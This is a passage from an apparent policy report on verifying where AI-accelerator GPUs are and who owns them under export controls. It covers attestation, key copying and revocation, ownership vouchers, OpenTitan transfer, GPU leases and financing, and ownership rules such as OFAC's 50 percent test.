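The longer a GPU fails to answer, the more likely it usually is to be missing. In a hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 GPUs and has secretly sold 5. On a given day, another 200 fail to answer for ordinary reasons. Only 5 of the 205 silent GPUs, about 2 percent, are missing, so visiting all of them would mostly waste an inspector's time. If the company repairs or reconnects 180 of those 200 within a week, 5 of the 25 still silent are missing, or 20 percent.

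A chip's failure to respond to attestation requests is more informative when it lasts and when a rule requires the operator to explain it, but someone still has to check in person. TechRadar reports that NVIDIA plans physical inspections after delivery to accompany its identity and location software. Signal delays can help locate a chip that responds, but not one that doesn't.

### When someone copies a key

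As Sakurai reports, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can expose the attestation keys of some current CPUs. This bears on step 6 of the argument above. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a paper on checking proprietary software on confidential-computing hardware, concludes that a party with an incentive to cheat should not have physical access to the machine that produces the evidence. It suggests a neutral host, such as a cloud company. Under export controls, however, the inspector may be checking the cloud company itself, which has physical access to the machines.

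Ansari describes the gap between attestation for commercial clouds and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access as substantial but narrowing. Ansari thinks governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. Signatures made with a copied key would look normal, so this approach would help with copied keys only if an inspector examined the hardware from time to time.

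The consequences of a copied key depend on which key it is. Someone with a chip's attestation key could impersonate that chip and report the firmware state recorded in the key's certificate. With the chip's fused identity key, they could also certify new attestation keys and so misstate the firmware. A copied factory signing key would be worse, because they could use it to create credentials for chips that do not exist. A key copied from one chip cannot be used to impersonate another, because its certificate ties it to the original chip. A dishonest owner or operator is therefore most likely to benefit from a copied key, since they could make a chip appear to be present after sending it elsewhere.

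The remedy is revocation, but the manufacturer must first learn of the problem. Sakurai notes that a manufacturer may take time to act on a report, which is one reason to let the organisation running a machine withdraw its own certificate immediately. Until the manufacturer or the organisation acts, the copy passes every check. Two replies sent seconds apart in the same chip's name, but with different firmware versions, would be a reason to investigate.

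NVIDIA's claims also allow for a "hold" on a certificate, which produces a warning. In certificate standards, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift, so it would suit a case in which NVIDIA suspects copying but has not confirmed it.

Revocation harms an innocent owner because the H100's identity key is in fuses, so NVIDIA cannot give the chip a new one. A revoked GPU that still computes correctly can no longer pass attestation, and a later buyer could not use it wherever the rules required a pass. Revocation also casts doubt on older results. If nobody knows when the key was copied, an inspector cannot tell which of the chip's past replies were genuine, and may need purchase records or an inspection to reconstruct where the chip was.

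### The privacy cost of a permanent identifier

The entity ID never changes, which makes it useful to an inspector but also threatens privacy. The IETF warns that such identifiers usually do not preserve privacy, since anyone who receives two results can tell whether they came from the same device. This could allow someone to track a person through their phone, but for a data-centre GPU the information at risk is mostly commercial.

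A tenant could use the identifiers to estimate the size of a cloud company's fleet. Suppose it rents 80 GPUs in January and 80 in March, and finds that 8 of the March GPUs were also in the January group. If the company assigns GPUs at random, the January group makes up about a tenth of the fleet, so the fleet has roughly 800 GPUs. Two tenants could also compare lists and learn that they had used the same machines. NVIDIA could learn more than any tenant, because verifiers query its revocation service about each chip's certificates. It could record which GPU someone checked and when, even if the verifier did everything else locally.

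To protect privacy, the IETF suggests obtaining the user's permission to use a device's permanent identifier, using it with only one recipient, or deriving a different identifier for each recipient by hashing the permanent one together with the recipient's identity. Derived identifiers would prevent two tenants from comparing their lists of identifiers, although one tenant could still estimate the size of the fleet. The certificate chain would also have to stay hidden, since the device's own certificate is also permanent. NVIDIA's service could do both by checking the chain itself and passing on only the derived identifier, because the IETF allows a verifier to alter claims for privacy.

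*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) considers a scheme in which cloud companies keep lists of their CPUs' permanent identifiers, so that users can check that a machine belongs to a cloud. It proposes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator of a service could then prove that its machine is in a particular cloud without disclosing which one.

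These protections make it harder to follow a chip from one company to the next. If a customs office and an export-control agency have different numbers for the same GPU, they cannot combine their records unless a trusted party can match the numbers. Even with its number hidden, a GPU may still be identifiable to a determined tenant. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* cites earlier research that told individual GPUs apart by small differences in timing.

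## Keys installed by the owner, and transfer of control

A chip's permanent identifier stays the same when the chip changes hands. Several technical standards let a later holder add its own key or certificate (an owner credential). In these standards, "owner" generally means the party with technical control of a device, regardless of who has legal title. In the hypothetical case, that would usually be the cloud company, which leases the server from the leasing company that has title to it.

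### Identities from the manufacturer and from the user

IEEE's *Secure Device Identity* (2018), also known as standard 802.1AR, distinguishes a device's factory identity from its identity on the network where it is used. The manufacturer provides an Initial Device Identifier (IDevID), which the device protects from modification. A network administrator can later create Locally Significant Device Identifiers (LDevIDs). A GPU's device credential corresponds to an IDevID.

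Pfaff explains in *Secure Device Identity Profile* that an initial identity is created during production, so it cannot include details such as a network address, while a local identity can. The cloud company could therefore give each server a local identity that contains its data centre and rack number. Nobody could move that identity to another machine without its private key. But anyone who administers a network can issue a local identity, including a thief who has installed a stolen server.

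The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, is drafting a way to add such identities to devices. Contributors include engineers from AMD, Broadcom, Google and NVIDIA. Several parts of the draft are still marked "TODO". The draft calls a party that certifies devices a "PKI owner". A public-key infrastructure (PKI) is a root key and the system for issuing certificates under it, so a PKI owner owns the certificate system but does not necessarily own the device. The cloud company and its tenant could both certify the same device, and each verifier would request the certificate it trusts.

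An operator that issues its own certificates to its devices can check them all against one root key, even if its servers contain parts from several manufacturers. These certificates also limit the damage if someone later steals a manufacturer's signing key, because counterfeits made with that key would lack the operator's certificate. The operator still has to trust the manufacturer's certificate when it issues its own.

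Before signing, the operator must confirm that the new public key comes from the right device. SPDM already has a command for requesting certificates, but the device signs its reply only with the new key, so the reply doesn't show which device sent it. With the draft's replacement command, the device can sign the new public key with a key that already has a certificate. The reply also includes the operator's nonce and lists what went into the new key.

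The list is useful because keys in the same chip can depend on different things. The draft's main example is Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. Caliptra's local identity key depends on a factory secret and on "field entropy", a value that the operator may burn into fuses when the device arrives. An attacker who extracted the factory secret during shipping would still lack the field entropy. Other keys also depend on the first changeable firmware and on the owner's configuration. If a tenant certifies one of these keys, the certificate stops working when the configuration changes and works again if the operator restores the old one. To withdraw the certificate permanently, the tenant has to revoke it separately.

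The Trusted Computing Group's platform certificates describe a whole machine. The machine's maker signs a list of components, which can include their serial numbers, and ties the list to the certificate of the machine's TPM. A list for the hypothetical server could include the eight GPUs, which would help connect them to a bill of sale for the server. If a company replaces a GPU, it can issue a "delta" certificate that records the change. These certificates show which parts were in the machine when someone signed the list, but not who owned them.

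### A transfer by voucher

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* (2026) describes a more elaborate scheme, which passes control of a device along the supply chain while it is still in its box. The scheme was designed with small connected devices in mind, but it suits any device that needs to find and trust a remote controller.

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical server has adopted the scheme. The maker sells the server to a distributor, which sells it to the leasing company, which leases it to the cloud company. In the factory, the maker stores a random identification number and a hash of its own public key on the server, and the server generates a secret. The maker then starts an "ownership voucher", a file that travels separately from the server. The voucher's header contains the identification number, a description of the model, a hash of the server's certificates and the maker's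 full public key. The server uses its secret to compute a keyed hash of the header, and the maker adds the hash to the voucher. At each handover, the party giving up control adds and signs an entry containing the next party's public key.

| Part of the voucher | Public key it contains | How it is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Server maker's | The server's keyed hash |
| Entry 1 | Distributor's | Server maker's signature |
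| Entry 2 | Leasing company's | Distributor's signature |
| Entry 3 | Cloud company's | Leasing company's signature |

Each entry also contains a hash of what came before it, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle. To sign an entry, a company needs its own private key and the next company's public key. The server can stay switched off throughout.

When the cloud company finally plugs the server in, the following happens:

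1. The server contacts a directory, called a rendezvous server, where the cloud company has registered its network address. It then connects to that address.
2. The server proves its own identity with its device credential.
3. The cloud company sends the voucher's header and signs a nonce that the server has chosen. The server confirms that the maker's public key matches the stored hash. It also recomputes the keyed hash, which would not match if someone had reprogrammed the server since the factory.
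4. The server checks entry 1 with the maker's key, entry 2 with the distributor's key and entry 3 with the leasing company's key.
5. It confirms that the key in entry 3 is the one that signed the nonce.

If any check fails, the server keeps its old credentials and tries again. If they all succeed, the cloud company installs its management software's credentials, a new identification number and the hash of a new public key. The server returns a new keyed hash, which the cloud company can use to start a new voucher if it later resells the server. The old voucher no longer works, but the server's attestation key stays the same.

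### Missing links and duplicate vouchers

If the distributor never signs entry 2, the leasing company cannot write the entry itself, because it lacks the distributor's private key. The server would reject any voucher missing that entry. FIDO Device Onboard's *manufacturer guide* says resellers need a way to match each voucher with a device in their inventory and extend it at each resale.

A company can also lose its private key or sign an entry that passes control to the wrong key. If the latest key-holder is known and willing, it can add an entry that passes control back to an earlier party, for example to return the goods for a refund. The earlier party can then cut the list back to the first appearance of its own key. Otherwise, somebody has to reset the device and install new credentials by the factory procedure.

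The ability to cut the list back is convenient, but it also leaves shorter, older versions of a voucher valid until the device first goes into service. The distributor still has its private key after the sale and may keep a copy of the voucher that ends at entry 1. It could sign one entry for the leasing company and another for a second buyer. Both vouchers would pass, because the server has no list of entries to compare them with. The server could end up under the control of whichever party it reached first.

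Once the cloud company has taken control, the distributor's key is useless, because the server has replaced the credentials that the old voucher relied on. The exception is an optional mode that lets a device keep the same credentials after onboarding, which is convenient for tests and for recovery by a trusted supplier. The FIDO Alliance warns that earlier participants still know these credentials, which can be a security problem if those participants belong to different organisations. A copy of the cloud company's private key would be more dangerous before onboarding, because anyone who had it could answer the server's challenge in the company's place.

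An inspector may not be able to identify the companies in a voucher. Its entries contain the companies' public keys but not necessarily their names, and the FIDO Alliance expects companies to change keys from time to time to make it harder for outsiders to map their supply routes. Companies can add names in an optional field or put each key in a certificate.

The voucher may also omit companies. If the server maker already knows who will operate the server, it can sign entry 1 directly to the cloud company. This would be sensible for a lease, because the leasing company may never switch the server on. However, the voucher would then not include the title-holder. The latest version of the scheme also lets the last key-holder authorise delegates to take control of devices on its behalf. A large company can keep the main key in its purchasing department and give each data centre a delegate certificate,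 so the party that sets up a server need not appear in the voucher either.

### Vouchers signed by the manufacturer

The IETF uses the word "voucher" for a different arrangement. In *A Voucher Artifact for Onboarding Protocols* (Watsen, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a voucher is a single document, signed by the manufacturer's signing authority, that identifies the certificate or public key representing the device's owner. The device then accepts configuration only from a party that can prove a connection to that key. The specification is awaiting publication and will replace a 2018 standard.

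No chain of sellers is involved, so the manufacturer has to find out who the owner is. Watsen and colleagues leave the method to the protocols that use the voucher. One such protocol, the IETF's *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, in its strongest modes uses information from the sales channel to identify the owner in advance. This comes closer to legal evidence than a bare public key does, but it depends on the manufacturer's sales records, which will name the wrong owner if a distributor has resold the device without telling the manufacturer.

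BRSKI allows resale only if the manufacturer authorises the transfer. A government might welcome this for AI chips, since it could require the manufacturer to refuse transfers to restricted buyers. But the manufacturer could also obstruct the second-hand market, and devices could become difficult to transfer if it went out of business.

The IETF designed vouchers mainly to make installation cheap and secure. Watsen and colleagues cite an evaluation of professional surveillance cameras that cost $500 on average. Installation by networking and security experts cost more than $1,000, while simple physical installation by non-experts cost less than $500. With a voucher, a non-expert can connect the camera without configuring it or knowing who paid for it.

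### Owner keys in OpenTitan

OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip that can serve as a root of trust. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the "silicon owner" is whoever may sign the code that the chip runs and the commands that transfer ownership. Whereas a FIDO voucher passes through several hands before the device is switched on, OpenTitan's procedure changes the state of the chip itself:

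1. The seller erases its secrets and signs a command to unlock the chip. The command contains a number unique to that chip and that period of ownership, so nobody can reuse an old one.
2. The buyer creates keys for signing code, unlocking the chip and approving the next owner. It sends the public halves to the seller.
3. The seller signs the buyer's keys. The chip's creator can do this instead.
4. The chip checks the signature, generates a new secret for the buyer and stores the buyer's keys.
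5. The chip restarts with the buyer's code. If the code has a valid signature, the chip disables the seller's keys and locks itself to the buyer.

The chip keeps the seller's keys until the last step, in case the new ones are faulty. A seller that keeps copies of its private keys therefore loses control only once the buyer's code has started successfully. A careful buyer would complete the procedure before paying in full.

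While the chip is unlocked, its attestation reports that it is unlocked and identifies no particular owner. After the transfer, the chip produces certificates associated with the new owner's identity. A verifier can therefore detect the transfer, but needs other records to find out which company is behind the new identity. The chip has room for two sets of owner keys, and it numbers successive owners without storing a full list of them. The designers have considered cryptographically linking each new owner's record to the previous one.

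The creator can approve a new owner but cannot unlock a locked chip. If a seller returns a chip without unlocking it, the creator cannot use this procedure to transfer it to a new owner. OpenTitan can also supply a "fixed owner" version, whose ownership cannot be transferred.

### Control and title

The IETF mailing list thread *maintain ownership* includes a proposal to define ownership as logical control, meaning the right to set and replace the key that a device relies on for firmware updates. Under this definition, a thief who gains control of a device becomes its owner. One participant found the definition attractive but objected that ownership implies the possibility of theft, and asked, "How do we know that control has been stolen?"

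The FIDO Alliance avoids the problem by making a smaller claim. Its "owner" has a right to run the onboarding procedure "and perhaps to operate the device", which may or may not correspond to legal ownership. The last key in a voucher could belong to several kinds of party without title:

- **A thief.** An employee of the leasing company copies its private key and signs the voucher over to an accomplice. Every signature is valid, and the server accepts the accomplice.
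- **A lessee.** The cloud company in the worked transfer has the last key because the leasing company gave it control for the length of the lease. Nobody has done anything wrong, and title has not moved.
- **A contractor.** Some customers let a cloud management service hold their ownership credentials. The service then appears as the owner, although it has neither bought nor rented the server.

Legal title can also change hands without any change to the keys, for example if a cloud company sells its servers to a leasing company to raise money and rents them back the same day. An inspector who relied on the keys would miss the sale.

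A complete voucher shows that someone with each company's private key approved the next key. If the inspector can match the keys to companies and has no reason to suspect theft, this is good evidence of an agreed handover. The voucher can also reveal that a server went through a distributor the operator had not mentioned. The inspector would need the contract to know whether the handover was a sale, a lease or a delivery for repair.

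### What AI accelerators support

NVIDIA allows customers' own certificates on its ConnectX-9 network card but not on the external roots of trust in its switch trays. It is unclear whether its GPUs accept certificates from other parties. The switch-tray restriction may not apply to them, because a GPU's root of trust is on the chip. The five certificates that Gu and colleagues describe on the H100 all come from NVIDIA or from the GPU itself, which suggests that the normal procedure does not use owner certificates but does not rule them out.

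An operator could partly work around a refusal by adapting Sakurai's scheme for CPUs. The operator would certify the GPU's fused identity key and keep the certificate in its own database. The Open Compute Project recognises several ways to distribute such certificates and considers storage on the device the most practical in many cases. The adapted scheme would let the operator recognise its own GPUs. Unlike Caliptra's field entropy, however, it would not add an operator's secret to the chip, so it would not protect against a copied fused key.

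None of the documented stages of H100 attestation requires a seller to release the GPU or a buyer to prove a right to it. The GPU's credential works for anyone who has the hardware and a suitable server. A voucher for the server would not change this, because a thief could move the GPUs to another machine that had never been part of the scheme.

AMD and Google engineers are contributing to the Open Compute Project's draft, but AMD's Instinct accelerators and Google's Tensor Processing Units may not implement it. A buyer who needs owner credentials would have to ask for them for each model, and check separately whether the device can store a certificate, whether it can derive a key from an owner's secret, and whether it can block anyone else from running it.

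### Resale, lock-out and disputed transfers

For a lawful operator, the main benefit of controlling the keys is that physical possession is no longer enough to take over the device. A thief who steals a locked OpenTitan chip cannot load their own code without the owner's keys. A buyer benefits at resale because the transfer procedure replaces the seller's credentials, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on the seller's promise to delete them. The buyer can also ask to see the transfer succeed, which would expose a seller that lacked the keys.

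Some choices made before a sale can limit the buyer's control of the device. A FIDO owner can permanently disable onboarding, so a buyer would have to reinitialise the device by some other method. An owner might do this for security, since an attacker might use onboarding to disable the device or steal control of it. In OpenTitan, the creator or a previous owner may attach restrictions to the keys it approves, such as requiring certain fuses to have certain values, and a later transfer cannot remove these restrictions.

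The corresponding danger is lock-out, in which a company that loses its unlock key may be unable to sell or repurpose working hardware. AI systems are especially vulnerable because of their price and size. The Trusted Computing Group says that machine-learning supercomputers with hundreds of racks have almost no slack, so widespread failures can leave the whole system idle, and that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. The group was writing about unreliable attestation, but losing a key that affected many components could have the same result.

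Backup copies of the keys protect against loss but are also easier to steal, because they are kept in more places. A manufacturer's override would also help. BRSKI gives the manufacturer the final decision on resale, OpenTitan gives it no power to unlock the device, and the FIDO Alliance permits a reset with new factory credentials. Any party that can restore a locked-out owner's access can also take the device from a rightful owner, by mistake or under pressure from a government.

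Disputes are harder to resolve than lost keys because both sides may have a reasonable claim. Suppose that each GPU in the hypothetical case has an OpenTitan-style lock, the leasing company stops paying the bank, and the bank claims the server. The cloud company has paid its rent and refuses to unlock the GPUs. The bank may be entitled to sell them, but a buyer could not run its own code on them. If the bank had demanded a copy of the unlock key when it made the loan, it could take control without going to court, even if it was wrong about the default. The parties could instead leave the key with an independent agent and agree in advance on the evidence the agent needs before releasing it. Without such an arrangement, a court could decide who is entitled to the GPUs and order the cloud company to unlock them, but the court could not sign the unlock command itself.

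## Legal ownership: title, leases, loans and corporate control

A court that had to choose between the bank and the cloud company would start with their contracts, because most countries have no official register of computer owners like those for cars, ships and aircraft. Even for a server that may cost several hundred thousand dollars, the proof of ownership is a set of commercial documents.

### How title passes, and how to prove it

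In the hypothetical case, the hardware company sells the server to the leasing company and ships it straight to the cloud company. When title passes depends on the contract and on national law. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for commercial law in the US states, title passes when the seller completes delivery, unless the parties agree otherwise. Under English law, title passes when the parties intend it to. German law requires an agreement to transfer ownership as well as delivery or a legal substitute for it, so signing a sale contract does not by itself make the buyer the owner. Courts usually apply the law of the place where the goods are, which may not be obvious for a server in transit.

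| Document | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sale contract | The parties agreed on a sale, and perhaps on when title passes | Whether the sale went ahead |
| Invoice | The seller asked the leasing company for payment | Whether anyone paid |
| Payment record | The leasing company paid | Whether the server arrived |
| Delivery note | The cloud company received the server | Whether it received it as buyer, lessee or repairer |
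| Lease | The cloud company agreed to rent the server | Whether the leasing company had title to begin with |

A seller can generally pass on only the title it has. If the hardware company had not yet paid for the GPUs, and its supplier had kept title until payment, the leasing company might not own them. English and German law allow this arrangement, but in US states the same clause gives the supplier only a security interest in the goods. Many countries also protect buyers who acted in good faith, so a missing document early in the chain doesn't always defeat a later buyer's title.

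Documents also go out of date. If the leasing company sells the server in June, its invoice from January is still genuine, and nobody has to publish the June sale. An inspector can look for later signs of ownership in insurance policies, tax returns and audited accounts. Accounts can be misleading, because current US and international rules generally require a company that leases equipment from another for more than a year to record its right to use the equipment as an asset. The server could therefore appear on the cloud company's balance sheet even though the leasing company owns it.

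### Leases, and leases that work like loans

In an ordinary lease, a cloud company rents a server and returns it when the lease ends. In a sale and leaseback, the company raises money by selling hardware it owns and immediately renting it back. *Sale-Leaseback, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes large cloud companies doing this with AI data centres and chips. An inspector who saw only the original invoice would wrongly name the cloud company as the owner, and would need the later bill of sale to identify the actual owner.

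The largest documented GPU lease closely resembles a loan. On 24 October 2026, SpaceX, which now also runs AI data centres, made a binding commitment to lease GPUs from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo Global Management. secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026) summarises the terms from SpaceX's filing with the US securities regulator. The equipment will arrive in batches, each with its own lease of about five years. At the start of each quarter, SpaceX will pay one-twentieth of the amount the lessor financed for the batch, plus interest, so twenty payments will repay the full amount.

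The lessor thus gets all its money back, as a lender would. Even if the contract calls the arrangement a lease, US law treats it as a loan secured on the equipment if the customer cannot cancel and the lease either lasts for the rest of the equipment's economic life or lets the customer buy it at the end for a token price. The customer then counts as the owner and the "lessor" as a creditor. Whether this applies to SpaceX would depend on the final contract and on how long a GPU of this generation remains worth running, so two lawyers with the same complete set of papers could disagree about who has title.

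### Companies that exist to own GPUs

The owner in such a deal is often a special-purpose company, which may have no staff and which a sponsor sets up to hold particular assets and the related debts. Its main purpose is to separate the assets from the finances of the companies around it, so that if the operator goes bankrupt, the operator's other creditors cannot easily claim the GPUs.

According to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, Saturn Funding Trust borrows money by issuing notes and passes it to a separate legal entity, which buys the GPUs and leases them to SpaceX. The rating agency KBRA does not expect the debt to appear on SpaceX's balance sheet, although SpaceX will have to record its lease obligations once the leases begin. CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* names BlackRock, Goldman Sachs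 Asset Management and accounts advised by KKR as the anchor investors.

OKDIARIO's *Es oficial* (2026) reports from the filing that SpaceX will choose the data centres. SpaceX will presumably run the GPUs itself, but it is less certain who will use them, because SpaceX also sells computing power to others. Particle.news' *SpaceX Files $920 Million‑a‑Month Google GPU Lease Ahead of IPO* describes a separate contract under which Google is to use about 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs on SpaceX's systems for roughly $920 million a month. SpaceX had to make those GPUs available by the end of September 2026, and the first leases from the Apollo company start in 2027, so Google's contract must have begun on other hardware.

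Special-purpose companies complicate the search for an ultimate parent. In some financings, a trust holds the company's shares so that neither the sponsor nor the lenders are its parent. The company holding title to the GPUs then belongs to no corporate group, and the organisations with real influence over the GPUs exercise it through contracts.

Knowing who owns a data center building does not establish who owns the chips inside. KBRA (2026) describes a Michigan campus that belongs to a special-purpose company formed by Related Digital and Blackstone. Oracle's cloud subsidiary leases all four buildings. An outsider could find the landowner in public property records, but not the owner of the servers.

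### Loans secured on GPUs

In a secured loan, the borrower normally keeps title and the lender receives a security interest, which is the right to take and sell the asset if the borrower defaults. In June 2025 Morgan Stanley arranged a $5 billion debt facility for xAI, an AI developer now part of SpaceX. McNulty (2026) reports in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that on default the lenders may take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered the loan. A default could therefore change who operates and uses the cluster without changing who holds title.

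Lambda, a US company that rents out GPUs, borrowed $926 million in August 2026. GPU servers and their revenue secure the loan, and a customer had already committed to using the hardware, according to Under30CEO's *Non Dilutive Funding*. In October, Lambda borrowed about $1 billion more for deployments ordered by two customers with investment-grade credit ratings. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes the second loan's structure.

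| Financing | Title-holder | Lender | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX lease, 2026 | Company managed by Apollo, once it has bought the GPUs | Investors in Saturn Funding Trust's notes | SpaceX | SpaceX, and possibly its cloud customers |
| xAI loan, 2025 | Probably xAI or a subsidiary | Apollo and others | xAI | xAI |
| Lambda loan, August 2026 | Probably Lambda or a subsidiary | Investors in a loan arranged by Morgan Stanley | Lambda | A customer with a contract |

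Apollo is a lender in one of these deals and manages the title-holder in another, so its name in a file does not establish what rights it has. A single operator can also have hardware under several arrangements, so two identical racks in SpaceX's data centres may have different owners. Ben's Bites' *Draft IPO prospectus* (2026), citing The Information, reports that SpaceX's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing disclosed a further $4.5 billion lease with the investment firm Valor Equity for equipment such as xAI's chips.

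The lenders can be hard to identify too, because investors trade their shares of large loans and notes. Banks are also entering the market in Asia. Chuang and Liu report in *Banks chase risky chip loans as Asia's $8.2 trn AI buildout* that five banks underwrote a $3.1 billion GPU loan to Zankore, a data-centre company in Indonesia, and that lenders worry about how quickly chips lose value. Morrison Foerster explain that the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips in countries including Indonesia. Lenders that seized GPUs there might need a US licence to sell them, which would reduce the value of their collateral.

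### What a public filing shows

Lenders' claims on servers are often recorded in a public register, although ownership is not. In the United States, a lender usually files a "financing statement" so that its claim ranks ahead of those of later creditors. The form lists the borrower, the lender or its agent, and the collateral, which may be described as broadly as "all assets".

If the bank in the hypothetical case filed a statement against the leasing company, anyone could learn that the bank claims a security interest in the leasing company's equipment. They would probably not learn:

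- the size of the loan, or whether the bank has paid it out, since a lender may file in advance;
- the number of GPUs or their serial numbers;
- the location of the server, because the bank files in the state where the borrower is incorporated;
- whether the leasing company owns the server at all;
- who runs the server and who uses it.

Leasing companies often file as well, in case a court later treats their lease as a loan. A filing against the cloud company may therefore concern a server that belongs to someone else. Filings can also remain in the register after the borrower has repaid the loan. An inspector can best use the register by searching under the operator's name to find out which banks and leasing companies to ask.

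Registers in other countries may contain more or less information. The British companies register includes a copy of the document that created the lender's claim, but does not list ordinary leases. German banks commonly take security over movable goods by having the borrower transfer title to the bank, with no public filing, while the borrower keeps using the goods. The lender would then also be the title-holder.

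Private documents are more precise, and a loan agreement or lease schedule may list every GPU by serial number, but the list goes out of date as failed GPUs are replaced. McNulty gives a failure rate for data-centre GPUs of roughly 9 percent a year. If the operator replaced each failed GPU with a new one, only about 62 percent of the original units (0.91⁵) would still be in place after a five-year lease, so a list of 10,000 GPUs would contain about 3,800 outdated serial numbers. The contract should specify who owns the replacements, and someone has to add them to the list.

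### Who owns the owner

Once the documents show that the leasing company holds title, a regulator may ask who owns the leasing company. Suppose its share register lists a law firm that holds the shares on behalf of an investment company, and one woman owns the investment company. The law firm is the legal owner of the shares, and the woman is the beneficial owner. The investment company is the ultimate parent if the law firm has no independent control over the shares.

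Rules that depend on a percentage of ownership need a way to count shares held through other companies. Suppose company A is on a restricted list, A owns 60 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C. Multiplication gives A's economic share of C as 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers financial sanctions, uses a cascading method instead:

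1. A owns at least 50 percent of B, so B is covered as if it were on the list itself.
2. B is covered, so all of B's shares in C count. They come to 50 percent, and C is covered too.

The method can also give a lower figure than multiplication. If a company falls below 50 percent, none of its own shareholdings count.

| Shareholdings | A's economic share of C | Share of C that counts | Is C covered? |
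|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of B; B owns 50% of C | 30% | 50% | Yes |
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 50% of C | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| A owns 49% of B; B owns 100% of C | 49% | 0% | No |
| A owns 49% of B; B owns 90% of C; A owns 10% of C directly | 54.1% | 10% | No |

The second row matches an example in OFAC's guidance. In the last row, the rule does not cover C, even though A would receive more than half of C's profits. The cascade lets a seller check each link in a chain separately, with a yes or no at each step. But its threshold is sharp, so a listed company can avoid it by selling 1 percent of a subsidiary.

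### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department adopted this method for export controls in the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which covers companies at least half owned by listed parties. Under the department's earlier "legally distinct" test, a foreign branch of a listed company was restricted, but a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity was not, unless the department listed it by name. According to the text of the rule in the Federal Register (2025), listed companies could set up new foreign companies to deceive exporters, and officials then had to find and list each one.

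If several listed parties own a company, the strictest licence terms that apply to any of them also apply to the company, whatever the size of that owner's share. In the rule's example, one owner needs a licence for every item under US export jurisdiction and can expect a refusal, while the other needs licences for fewer items and gets a case-by-case review. Their joint subsidiary is treated like the first owner, even if that owner holds only 15 percent and the other holds 35 percent.

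Sellers must find out who owns their customers, and they are liable for violations even if they made an honest mistake. A seller who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but cannot determine how much, must resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. A large minority stake or a shared board member doesn't trigger the rule by itself but calls for further checks. The rule covers only foreign companies, so it doesn't apply to a US company whose majority owner is listed.

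The department suspended the rule for one year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule will take effect again on that date unless the Bureau acts. The date matches the end of an extended trade truce between the United States and China, and National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool, so another postponement is possible. OFAC's own 50 percent rule for financial sanctions still applies during the suspension.

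### Ownership compared with headquarters

The November 2026 rule on remote access depends instead on whether a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another restricted place. The two tests cover different companies. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company that is on no list fails the headquarters test, but the Affiliates Rule would not affect it. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Dubai-based company that is on a list passes the headquarters test, but the Affiliates Rule would affect it.

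The headquarters test can be difficult to apply to a joint venture. If a listed Chinese company and a Malaysian company each own half of a data-centre firm in Malaysia, the Affiliates Rule would cover the firm, because 50 percent ownership is enough. It is less clear which shareholder, if either, is the ultimate parent. But a headquarters is often easier to find than a complete list of shareholders, particularly for a private company. A company can try to avoid the headquarters test by moving its senior managers abroad, while to avoid the ownership test it must transfer shares, or at least appear to.

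### Shell companies and nominees

A shell company exists legally but does little or no business of its own. A nominee holds shares or a directorship in their own name on someone else's instructions. Both have lawful uses, and many special-purpose companies are technically shells. But a restricted buyer can also use the two together to pass a check in which every document is genuine.

Suppose a company on a restricted list wants the eight-GPU server. It pays a corporate services firm to form a new company in a third country. An employee of the firm becomes the new company's director and sole registered shareholder, and signs a private agreement to hold the shares for the restricted company. The hardware company asks the new company for its certificate of incorporation, share register and director's passport. It receives all three, and none of the names is on a restricted list. The private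 agreement would change the result of this check, but the hardware company never sees it.

A 50 percent rule does not solve this problem, because the seller would calculate the percentage from the false share register. The seller has to look beyond the documents. It should ask more questions if a three-week-old company orders millions of dollars' worth of GPUs, or if a buyer pays from another company's account or shares an address with hundreds of other firms. The Entity List already includes some addresses where corporate secretarial or logistics companies have been linked with a high volume of diversion. Interest in such checks grew in 2026 after allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of NVIDIA, had diverted chips to China.

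A beneficial-ownership register adds a company's formal statement of who ultimately owns or controls it. Britain has had a public one since 2016, which generally covers anyone with more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes. The listed company's nominee would have to lie to a government agency, which is a crime in many countries. Investigators can also search by person and find that one individual owns or controls a dozen apparently unrelated buyers.

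Companies still supply the information about their beneficial owners. Britain began requiring identity checks for directors and beneficial owners only in November 2025, and these checks confirm that a nominee is a real person without revealing whose instructions the nominee follows. Thresholds also leave gaps. The British share test covers only holdings of more than 25 percent, so four equal partners would all fall outside it, although a partner who controlled the company in some other way should still be registered.

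Access to beneficial ownership registers varies between countries. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that had opened member states' registers to the general public, so a chip seller may have to show a legitimate interest before it can search one. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government, so a seller may have to ask a US company directly for this information.

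## Cloud operators, tenants and the US remote-access rule

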